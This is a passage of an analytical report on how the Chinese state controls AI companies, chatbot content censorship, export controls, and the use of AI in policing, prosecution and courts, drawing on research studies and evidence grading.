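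Travel controls give officials power over individuals regardless of who owns the company. Liang can keep every vote in DeepSeek and still need permission to leave the country. The controls also take away a source of bargaining power that skilled people have elsewhere, the threat to go and work in another country. The drawback for China is that ambitious young researchers may now leave early in their careers, before they are important enough for anyone to stop them.

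The state can block the sale of a company in much the same way. InternetUA reports that Beijing eventually made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. Both the buyer and the sellers wanted the deal, so this is one of the clearest cases of the state overriding a private AI company's commercial choice.

### What happened to Jack Ma

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, told senior officials and bankers in Shanghai that Chinese regulation stifled innovation and that the country's banks had a pawnshop mentality. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share offering in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the offering the next day. He then disappeared from public view for nearly three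 months. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, keeping about 6 per cent of the votes.

Regulators had good reasons to worry about Ant. It arranged consumer loans on a huge scale but kept only about 2 per cent of the lending on its own balance sheet, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. Alibaba did pressure merchants not to sell on rival sites, which is why it was fined. But regulators had known about both problems for years, and the exchange had already approved the offering. The timing suggests that the speech, or the confidence behind it, made them act more urgently.

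The punishment mattered mostly for its effect on other founders, who learned that fame, wealth and foreign shareholders would not protect them. Several stepped back from their companies over the following year. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders, including Liang Wenfeng. Ma's rehabilitation lets the party show that a chastened owner can return to favour. It is hard to measure how much the punishment still deters founders, because those who don't criticise the government may be afraid or may agree with it.

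Of these levers, this one comes closest to domestic power concentration in the strict sense. Officials did not need to own any part of Ant to take control of money and decisions away from Jack Ma, a member of the business elite whose cooperation the party had found useful.

### What Chinese models and chips protect against

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future*, Premier Li Qiang discussed China's dependence on foreign open-source language models with experts in March 2024, and the experts also worried that Chinese chips were immature. China has largely ended its dependence on foreign models, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish open-weight models. The American block of June 2026 changed little for users in China because OpenAI and Anthropic already refused to serve them.

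China is therefore well protected against a foreign cut-off of models, much better than the Gulf states are. It is also well protected against foreigners shaping the models, since the developers and their regulators are Chinese. Its protection against foreigners watching users may have at least one gap. In September 2026 the CAC was examining whether DeepSeek and another developer, Moonshot AI, had passed users' questions to Anthropic's Claude. If they had, some Chinese users who thought they were dealing with a domestic company were having their questions sent to a foreign one.

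Chips are still the weak point. According to Zhidongxi's summary, DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target in October partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising. That would matter less if DeepSeek had a satisfactory Chinese substitute. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, but it went back to Nvidia for training after persistent technical failures. It used Huawei chips for the easier job of running the finished model.

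American chip controls have helped to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese rivals have found workarounds, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). American guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries closed one of these workarounds, but data centres already in operation can continue, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*. Washington's November 2026 rule on rented computing will restrict another. The United States can therefore still slow the development of the next generation of Chinese models, though it can't stop the use of existing ones.

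Two state-backed or state-favoured chipmakers, the foundry SMIC and the memory producer CXMT, were among the investors in DeepSeek's second round. A serious external check would require closer ties between developers and domestic suppliers. Those ties would also leave the developers dependent on a few companies that Beijing can direct more easily than it can direct Nvidia.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

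On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the export control list. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the party newspaper Global Times. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work.

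A foreigner who uses DeepSeek through a website, an app or a programming interface would not need a Chinese licence, even if the model contained restricted technology. The controls would apply to a company that wanted to install such a model on servers abroad, because that would transfer the technology. Models that are already public are exempt, and open-source releases would get a simpler licensing procedure.

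The ministry says it partly wants to prevent misuse, such as AI systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. This concern is reasonable, and American officials share it. The policy also suits Beijing, because a published model can't be recalled, but Beijing could order a Chinese company to cut off foreign customers who use a model through its servers. China would then have the same kind of power to cut off others that frightened governments when Washington used it in June.

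At home, the draft gives officials a say when a developer would otherwise escape their control. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, a month before the public consultation closed on 15 November. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), which cites an account linked to state television. Officials learn of a release through registration and can veto it by refusing a licence. A trade lawyer in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) expects the requirement to also cover cross-border investments and company deals.

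In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Three weeks later China's Ministry of Commerce added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, as Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm that made TikTok valuable. The change protected ByteDance from a forced sale to foreigners, but it also meant the company could no longer decide for itself whether to sell.

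### How far the companies can bargain

Another interpretation is that the party mostly follows a market that the companies' founders understand better than it does. On this view, the companies publish open-weight models because free models attract developers and customers, they raise money from whoever offers it, and they obey rules for the same reason that businesses elsewhere do. Some even profit from the rules. Ryan and colleagues document that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller firms. Liang set his own terms for the largest financing in Chinese AI, and state funds accepted them.

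The companies also negotiate. From June 2026 the commerce ministry held closed meetings about foreign access to the best Chinese models with firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The October draft is closer to light registration. This is consistent with successful lobbying, but equally consistent with the ministry having wanted Chinese models to spread abroad and never having intended to choose the strictest option.

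It is also unclear whose comments, if any, influenced an earlier revision of the export list. The ministry published a draft in December 2022, took comments, and a year later cut the list from 164 items to 134, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023).

The best-documented retreat was over the 2023 rules on generative AI. The CAC's draft, published in April, would have made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data and their chatbots' answers. Companies and legal scholars objected that no language model could meet such a standard. The final rules, issued in July, included specific changes the industry had requested. They called on developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, exempted systems not offered to the public, and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced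 banned content.

The ban on content that threatens the party's rule survived the revision. The companies won concessions on the cost and technical feasibility of compliance, where the government also wanted them to succeed. They lost in the disputes over Ant and Manus, which concerned public criticism and foreign ownership. Liang's financing raised neither issue, since all his outside investors were Chinese and he has never publicly challenged a regulator.

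## China's rules on what chatbots may say

The content ban in Article 4 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services survived industry lobbying in 2023 and took effect on 15 August that year. The article requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and, on paper, democracy and freedom. It also bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Engineers can't build a filter for harm to the nation's image until someone decides which sentences count as harmful. Over the next two years, officials and companies worked out how to make such decisions and tally the results.

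### Approval before launch

Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the CAC before the public can use it. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services completed the process in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Requiring approval before launch gives the CAC a lot of leverage, because a developer that has already paid for chips and staff has no public customers until the CAC approves its service.

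The CAC also checks services after launch. Pan and Xu quote the CAC as saying that a campaign begun in April 2025 led the developer BaiChuan to stop using questionable data sources, and another company, 360, to get better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The CAC has some reason to exaggerate its success, but nobody has produced comparable evidence for golden shares.

### What the national standard measures

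The detailed tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists the standard's drafters, which include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security as well as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, developers that have to pass the tests themselves.

The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight come under socialist core values, including terrorism and pornography as well as subversion and harm to the national image. The other 23 include discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and unreliable medical information. Most of the list would look normal in an American company's safety policy. But since the same staff and filters handle both pornography and the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, outsiders can't easily tell how much of a Chinese company's safety work is political.

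The first limit applies to sources of training data, such as a website or a published dataset. If more than 5 per cent of a sample from a source contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer may not use that source. For example, if one in ten articles in a Hong Kong newspaper's archive broke the content rules, the developer would have to exclude the whole archive, including the articles that complied.

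Developers then filter the data they have kept, and assessors check the result. They also test the finished model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and with two smaller banks of questions that it should refuse or should answer. For manual checks of the training data, the number of items that may fail is:

4,000 × (1 − 0.96) = 160

The same arithmetic gives the other limits, assuming the smallest permitted sample:

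| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions from the main bank | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

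The questions a model should answer (last row) include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything about China. This protects users from a chatbot too timid to be useful, but it also means the developer has to train the model to give an account of Chinese politics that the assessors will accept.

The 5 per cent limit on sources and the 90 per cent pass mark for answers are in the standard's main text, but the 4,000-item sample, the 2,000-question bank and the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". Ryan and colleagues present the appendix figures as obligations. The whole standard is formally voluntary. Its catalogue entry, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), classes it as recommended. A developer would still be unwise to ignore it, because one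 of its stated purposes is to support registration. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while companies are releasing new models so quickly.

How broadly the political categories apply depends on the test questions. Ryan and colleagues looked at a benchmark that Fudan University and a state standards institute released in 2024 to accompany the rules. Under violations of socialist values, it lists the question "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" and another about how citizens can criticise policy without breaking the law.

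### Where the censorship happens

A developer can censor a model at several stages, starting with the training data. Filtering that data leaves gaps in the model's knowledge. It is also a crude method, because data broad enough to make a model useful will still contain a good deal of forbidden material.

In later training, people write or rate answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the approved kind. Engineers who spoke anonymously to the Hong Kong outlet Initium Media compared this to Whac-a-Mole, since users keep inventing new euphemisms. The effects sometimes show in the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model displays before it answers. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) reports that when R1 was asked about the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, it reasoned about how to avoid prompting negative comments about the government. A model's written reasoning isn't a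 reliable record of how it reached an answer, so evidence from inside the model is useful. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature (a recurring pattern in a model's calculations) for alignment with the Chinese government in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

Filters separate from the model screen users' questions and the model's answers. The standard's appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes how the filter in DeepSeek's app sometimes acts late, so the user sees an answer appear and then vanish. In these cases, the filter removes an answer that the model's training did not prevent.

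The main text of the standard also requires companies to set a limit on how often a user may enter banned material, and to take measures such as suspending the service for anyone who exceeds it. To apply that rule, a company has to keep some record of who asked what.

Baidu's search engine and the social network Weibo have both built DeepSeek into their services, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). An ordinary search can therefore return an answer subject to these controls, even if the user never opens a chatbot.

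### How Chinese and foreign models compare

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times for most of the models. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

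Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

Neither weaker capabilities nor training on an already censored internet seems enough to explain why Chinese models do badly on such questions. The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, and asking in English instead of Chinese made less difference than switching to a foreign model. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 Measures took effect, although its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. The exact rates are a poor guide to current products because three of the four Chinese models date from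 2023.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer, better-designed experiment for *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activities and changed only the names of the places and the government. Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao, refused 86 per cent of the English requests set in China, 24 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in invented cities. General caution can't explain a gap that large. Kimi, a model from Moonshot AI, gave a framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

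The experiment also separated expressing an opinion from organising other people. Averaged over all three settings, the Chinese models refused:

| | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Against the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models therefore refused requests to help organise support for the government more often than requests to help criticise it. This fits older research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated a lot of criticism but removed posts that might lead people to act together. People who learn to organise in support of a policy can later use the same skills to oppose one.

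The models still refused a great deal of plain criticism, which may not suit the party, because public complaints help a ruler find out which officials are failing. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may censor too much because they expect a heavier penalty for letting something through than for blocking it. Alternatively, training against other kinds of harm may have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks political. The experiment can't separate these causes or prove that regulation produced the refusals. American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23 per cent of requests set in China and none set in the foreign democracy.

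Language changes the form of the censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the difference between requests set in China and abroad fell from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often dodged the question without refusing to answer. They did this in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, so a test that counts only refusals will make a Chinese-language chatbot look freer than it is.

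Most users would notice little effect from these rules on most topics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material from Wikipedia articles and found refusal rates of 2.5 to 2.7 per cent for DeepSeek, within the range of 1.2 to 3.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT models. DeepSeek's sensitive topics extend beyond China, however. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026), which is not a neutral source, found DeepSeek's answers fairly neutral on Estonia's independence in 1991 but more ideological and evasive on recent events.

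These tests are all third-grade evidence that Chinese companies use the controls on the public. None of them measures how the controls affect what Chinese users believe or do.

### What DeepSeek knows about strikes

Independent labour organising is illegal in China, though labour disputes are common. Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* describes an experiment that tested DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on five situations. The situations included workers' rights in a Guangdong electronics factory, long hours at technology companies in Hangzhou, a protest by delivery drivers, and the 2018 Jasic dispute, in which the authorities arrested workers who had tried to form an independent union.

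DeepSeek blocked direct questions about strikes and independent unions, sometimes deleting an answer it had begun to write. Yet its other answers showed detailed knowledge of Chinese workplaces, including how managers divide a workforce and why workers' representatives need protection. It also gave the addresses and phone numbers of local government offices without being asked. ChatGPT discussed the subject freely but relied on templates, and recommended an organisation that had shut down years earlier. Gemini was more accurate about the law, but kept telling workers to consult a lawyer, whom most could not afford.

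The model with the most information on the subject was thus also the most restricted. The ranking of the three models is tentative, because the experiment was small and Gazzetta gives no counts and reports that DeepSeek's answers to the same question varied. The evidence that DeepSeek had the information is firmer, because it produced the details. Filtering of its training data evidently did not remove them, and later controls accounted for most of the restriction. Users can sometimes get past those controls, but a researcher with time to experiment is more likely to do so than a worker who has just lost a month's wages.

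### Censorship as a product

Chinese law makes every online platform responsible for what its users post. A small games company or discussion forum can't afford to build software that recognises a banned slogan in a photograph, so it buys the software from a larger company.

Tencent sells a system called Tianyu, which scans text, images, audio and video. The company also uses it on its own messaging services, WeChat and QQ. Baidu's system estimates the probability that an item breaks the rules, then blocks it, slows its spread or sends it to a human reviewer. Customers can use it through the cloud or install it on their own servers, an option that suits state bodies. There is less evidence that ByteDance sells such tools. Ryan and colleagues say it does, but they describe in detail only the systems that moderate its own video app, Douyin.

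This market makes censorship cheaper for the state because the party sets the requirement, while private companies pay to develop the software and spread the cost over many customers. The market also gives the industry less reason to resist stricter rules, since they burden the forum but bring in business for Tencent.

The same tools can also be used on more private communication. One Tencent product screens group chats and internal announcements on workplace platforms. Baidu says it has cooperated with the police in more than 100 criminal cases, though its tools for that work focus on fraud and cybercrime.

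Outsiders learn how these products perform mostly from the sellers' marketing, which is weak evidence of accuracy, even if it is good evidence that a sale took place. Job advertisements suggest that the software still needs a lot of human help. In a sample of 100 advertisements from 2025, Ryan and colleagues found companies hiring people to review content, most often for 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Employers wanted political judgement, which the software lacks, and expected reviewers to report its mistakes so that engineers could correct them.

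### What survives when a model leaves China

When somebody runs an open-weight Chinese model abroad, the developer's external filters no longer apply. Ryan and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) tested how much difference this makes. They used 160 images across 12 sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, along with 40 control images. They asked six models to describe each image and explain its significance in English, simplified Chinese (used on the mainland) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong).

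Through Alibaba's international cloud service, Qwen responded to fewer than 30 per cent of the sensitive images. It also did not respond to some control images, including pictures of protests in other countries, such as Black Lives Matter marches. Through an American host, Qwen responded to 98 per cent of the sensitive images in English, 80 per cent in simplified Chinese and 65 per cent in traditional Chinese. Zhipu's GLM responded to almost everything on an American host, but through Zhipu's own service it gave no response to images of party leaders or Uyghur protests.

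Much of the blocking therefore came from the companies' services and did not carry over when the models were hosted elsewhere. Nearly all of Qwen's remaining refusals were in the model's own words, which suggests that they came from its training. Responses could also be heavily slanted. When shown a march in support of the Dalai Lama, the American-hosted Qwen wrote in English about Tibetan autonomy and human rights, but in traditional Chinese it mostly affirmed that China's territory was inviolable. One weakness of the test is that the researchers told each model its name and developer, which may have made the Chinese models more careful.

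Censorship trained into one model can also pass to another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues showing that R1's censorship carried over to its distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate its answers. This makes it more plausible that the Emirati model K2 Think inherited some political tendencies from Qwen.

Foreign developers can undo at least some of this censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that retrained R1 on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid, and others that found and removed the parameters most closely associated with it. Both methods reportedly reduced political refusals while keeping most of the model's ability. A company in China could make the same changes to the published weights but could not lawfully offer the result to the public.

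## AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that unrest in China led local police to buy more facial recognition, that these purchases weakened later unrest, and that the contracts helped the suppliers develop more software. Their title refers to a cycle in which AI strengthens an autocracy and the autocracy's spending improves the AI.

This is grade-four evidence, meaning that someone measured a tool's effect, and no evidence from the Gulf is nearly as strong. But the purchases date from 2013 to 2019, before the police had large language models. Evidence on police use of these models is newer and much more limited.

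### Counting unrest and police purchases

The unrest figures come from the GDELT Project, which uses software to extract events, with their places and dates, from news reports around the world. The team used its records of 9,267 events in China from 2014 to 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for aid or a change of leader, and threats, such as threats to start a boycott.

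To track purchases, the team collected nearly 3 million contracts that Chinese government bodies signed between 2013 and 2019, and matched them to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 contracts with these companies. In a 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, nearly the province's whole population.

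Beraja and colleagues then followed each prefecture (the level of government between a province and a county) from quarter to quarter. When unrest rose by about 18 events (one standard deviation), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.7 contracts (0.2 standard deviations) in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the images the software needs.

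### Why the study needed the weather

Unrest and police purchases might have a common cause. For instance, a construction boom could bring both land disputes and the tax revenue to buy surveillance equipment. The team therefore looked at unrest caused by the weather, which is close to random.

Workers in two cities may be equally angry about unpaid wages, but on a day when protests break out across the country, the weather may keep people at home in only one of them. This difference in unrest is unrelated to the cities' budgets or police chiefs, so if the city with the protests then buys more facial recognition, the unrest is probably the reason.

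Beraja and colleagues used a statistical procedure to search 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted unrest, which left them less room to pick convenient ones. The strongest predictor was thunder on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Weather alone predicted little, presumably because it matters only when people already have a reason to protest.

When the team used only the unrest that this procedure predicted, the estimated effect on purchases rose to 0.38 standard deviations. That is probably too high, because the procedure divides the data at random and the median estimate across 100 different divisions was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison.

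### What facial recognition did to unrest

It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the police bought more facial recognition in places that had more unrest. A city could have both a lot of facial recognition and a lot of protests for that reason alone. According to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, the researchers "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest.

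They asked instead whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more facial recognition. It did. In a prefecture with an average stock of the technology, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest-prone weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the increase was smaller:

0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69

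With the larger stock, the weather led to about 13 additional events in three months, compared with 17 with the smaller stock. The larger stock cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, but it did not cut the total number of protests by that much, because it made almost no difference in average weather.

The team repeated the calculation for other things a prefecture might have more of:

| One standard deviation more of | Change in the effect of unrest-prone weather | Distinguishable from zero? |
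| --- | --- | --- |
| Police facial recognition | −25% | Borderline |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | −62% | Yes |
| Police cameras alone | +6% | No |
| Facial recognition in public banks, hospitals and schools | −5% | No |
| Past unrest | −1% | No |

Cameras alone had no clear effect, perhaps because footage is of limited use until somebody can identify the people in it. The row for banks, hospitals and schools is a placebo test. Facial recognition in those places did not show the same pattern as facial recognition in police stations, as it should have if well-run local governments simply bought more technology and had less unrest. Local leaders' ambitions did not explain the result either, and it held after the team accounted for past police hiring.

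The estimate for police facial recognition is imprecise, however. Its margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half, and overlaps with the margin for the placebo. The reduction was about a third for protests alone, but too small to distinguish from zero for public demands.

Police forces that bought more facial recognition hired about six fewer recruits a year later, against an average of 59 per prefecture, and a larger share of those hired were desk officers. This could matter to a ruler who worries that officers may not obey. But the figures cover new recruits, not the size of the force, and the fall in hiring is only weakly statistically significant.

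### What the companies gained

After winning its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 additional software products over two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that police work gives a company access to large amounts of footage, and what it learns from that footage can also improve a product for shops. Companies gained less when their first contract came from another part of government in a place with similar unrest.

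The contracts also made companies about three times as likely to start exporting, but only 1 per cent of companies with such contracts exported anything, about a dozen firms at most.

Beraja and colleagues counted software registrations, and concede that most of the new products were small improvements. They found no sign that other facial-recognition companies lost out, but couldn't tell whether money and engineers had moved away from other kinds of AI. In *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, Laursen (2023) quotes one of the four economists, Noam Yuchtman, who compares such a shift to a bodybuilder skipping leg day. Yuchtman adds that innovative people may leave an autocracy.

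Still, the result connects the two claims about national AI, because spending on control at home helped build an industry that can supply China with its own software and reduce its need for foreign products.

### How far to trust the result

News reports are an imperfect record of unrest because police who can identify protesters may also be better at keeping a protest out of the news. Recorded unrest would then fall further than actual unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that their own counts closely match those from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. These points support the totals but are weaker evidence that reporting remained equally complete in the prefectures that bought the most technology.

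Some protests may also have moved elsewhere. If facial recognition drives ten protests from one city to the next, the gap between the two cities widens by 20, although the national total stays the same. The team counts protests by quarter, so many that people postpone for a few days still fall in the same quarter. It reports no test for protests that moved to another prefecture or online.

A few places probably have a large influence on the results. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, but the standard deviation was 18.5, so some had far more than the rest. The main analysis also leaves out contracts that provincial governments signed. In Xinjiang, where the state's surveillance of Uyghurs is most intense, these made up almost 40 per cent of the security contracts for AI.

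The weather was close to random, but police forces chose how much facial recognition to buy. A force that bought a lot may also have recruited informers or put more pressure on local websites, and the placebo tests don't rule that out. The data are public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

The direction of the finding is still credible because it fits the timing of the purchases and the result of the placebo test, but the size is much less certain. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, after years of heavy spending on surveillance, people in many cities joined the "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns. Ryan and colleagues write that the authorities tracked protesters and visited them at home, including some who had covered their faces. In that case surveillance, which included phone tracking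 as well as cameras, was more useful for finding protesters than for keeping them off the streets.

The study also does not show what a ruler gains by owning the supplier. The companies in it include Yitu, a private specialist; Hikvision, which a state-owned electronics group controls; and a unit of Baidu. Beraja and colleagues measured the effect of a tool that the police could buy from state-owned or private suppliers, but they did not compare the two kinds of supplier.

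### Language models in police work

Official claims about newer systems are bolder but have less evidence behind them. The state media article *AI-empowered safety* (蔺, 2026) calls AI a main driver of a 12.8 per cent fall in criminal cases in 2025. But the article gives only a national total, which could have fallen for many reasons. It would count as fourth-grade evidence if it compared places with and without the new systems.

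The party calls putting AI into security work "intelligentization". Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, describes it as a way to manage threats to the regime that might also create new vulnerabilities. One problem it addresses is an excess of information. A camera can identify a face, but officers still have to connect the face to a car, an address and a case file, which different departments may hold.

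Many Chinese cities have tried to combine such records in a "city brain". The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, had access to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, ordered a platform that could pass alarms up to this system, and Baidu got the job. The order covers illegally parked vehicles and street vendors, and also requires software that raises an alarm when crowds gather. This is second-grade evidence of a sale. The procurement document is the only proof of the crowd alarm, and it doesn't specify what kind of crowd would trigger one. Pudong has not announced any use of language models in its city brain.

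Hangzhou said in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek's R1 model to its city brain, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan, a county in the north-western province of Gansu, said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. These announcements are weak third-grade evidence of use, because DeepSeek was fashionable in early 2025 and a police bureau could get credit for installing it whether or not officers found it useful.

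None of these announcements shows that DeepSeek sold anything to the police. R1 is an open-weight model, so a county bureau can run it without the company's help or knowledge.

Ryan and colleagues judge that the use of generative AI in these surveillance networks is still at a fairly early stage. Their most concrete example of an arrest is from 2020, before the current language models. Hangzhou's police system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The source is the police ministry's newspaper, which would be unlikely to report a mistaken match.

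Mistakes are better documented in Xinjiang. Police there used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help decide which Uyghurs to investigate and detain. Early versions wrongly classed some people as high risk, and police had orders to follow the software without question. This is strong third-grade evidence about an older kind of AI, and it gives reason to doubt that officers would overrule a language model.

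Some police products are marketed as doing more than identifying people. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports that manufacturers at a police-equipment exhibition in Beijing showed cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even their core motivation. A camera could plausibly measure a pulse, but the claim about motivation is implausible. A trade-fair display doesn't establish that anyone bought the cameras, so they don't meet the second grade.

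### iFlytek and the 206 System

iFlytek has the best-documented role of any company across the justice system. It began in 1999 as a voice-recognition business and later added facial recognition and a language model called Spark. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies were using Spark, including 28 courts.

The state owns only part of iFlytek. The company's shares trade in Shenzhen, and its founder, Liu Qingfeng, still leads it. The state-owned phone company China Mobile has long been one of its largest shareholders, with around a tenth of the shares. In 2017 the government chose iFlytek to lead a national programme on speech technology, which gives it one feature of a champion, but its ownership is closer to that of a state-aligned developer. In 2019 the United States put it on a trade blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

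iFlytek's most important product for the courts is Shanghai's 206 System. In 2017 the party commission that oversees the police, prosecutors and courts told the city to develop software for handling criminal cases. The system went into service in 2019 and combines records from all three. Some of its functions could protect suspects, such as checking whether the evidence is complete. It also advises on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest, and rates how dangerous the person is to society.

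Two academics with inside access studied data from 2018 to 2021 and found that recommendations on arrest, detention and bail used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. A poor suspect could therefore stay in custody while a richer one accused of the same offence is released. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation but did not fully disclose the data behind it, the model or its accuracy, so a defence lawyer could hardly challenge it.

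This is the best evidence on AI in Chinese criminal justice. It is firmly third-grade and comes from people who could examine the system, not from a supplier or a press office. But the software it describes predates current language models, and the academics did not measure how often a recommendation changed a decision.

### Prosecutors and judges

Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023 and added DeepSeek in March 2025. The resulting system reviews evidence, recommends sentences and looks for "deviations" by prosecutors. If the model recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, the prosecutor has to explain why, fill in an approval form and send it to a senior official. The same applies when the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation.

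Both examples concern leniency. A prosecutor who agrees with a harsh recommendation has no form to fill in, so a busy one has a reason to agree. The rule also concentrates domestic power on a small scale, because it moves some control over decisions from individual prosecutors to their superiors and to whoever sets up the model, without changing the criminal law. It has a respectable purpose too, since a prosecutor who drops a case may have taken a bribe, and courts in different places have given very different sentences for similar crimes. The account of the rule is official and gives no figures on how often prosecutors depart from the model.

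iFlytek also built a system that Anhui province launched in April 2025 for common offences such as theft and dangerous driving. It reportedly reduces the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70 per cent. If that is accurate, it is a measured effect on workload, which is not the same as an effect on anyone's power. In Jiangsu province, a tender from December 2024 is the only proof of a planned upgrade to the prosecutors' system.

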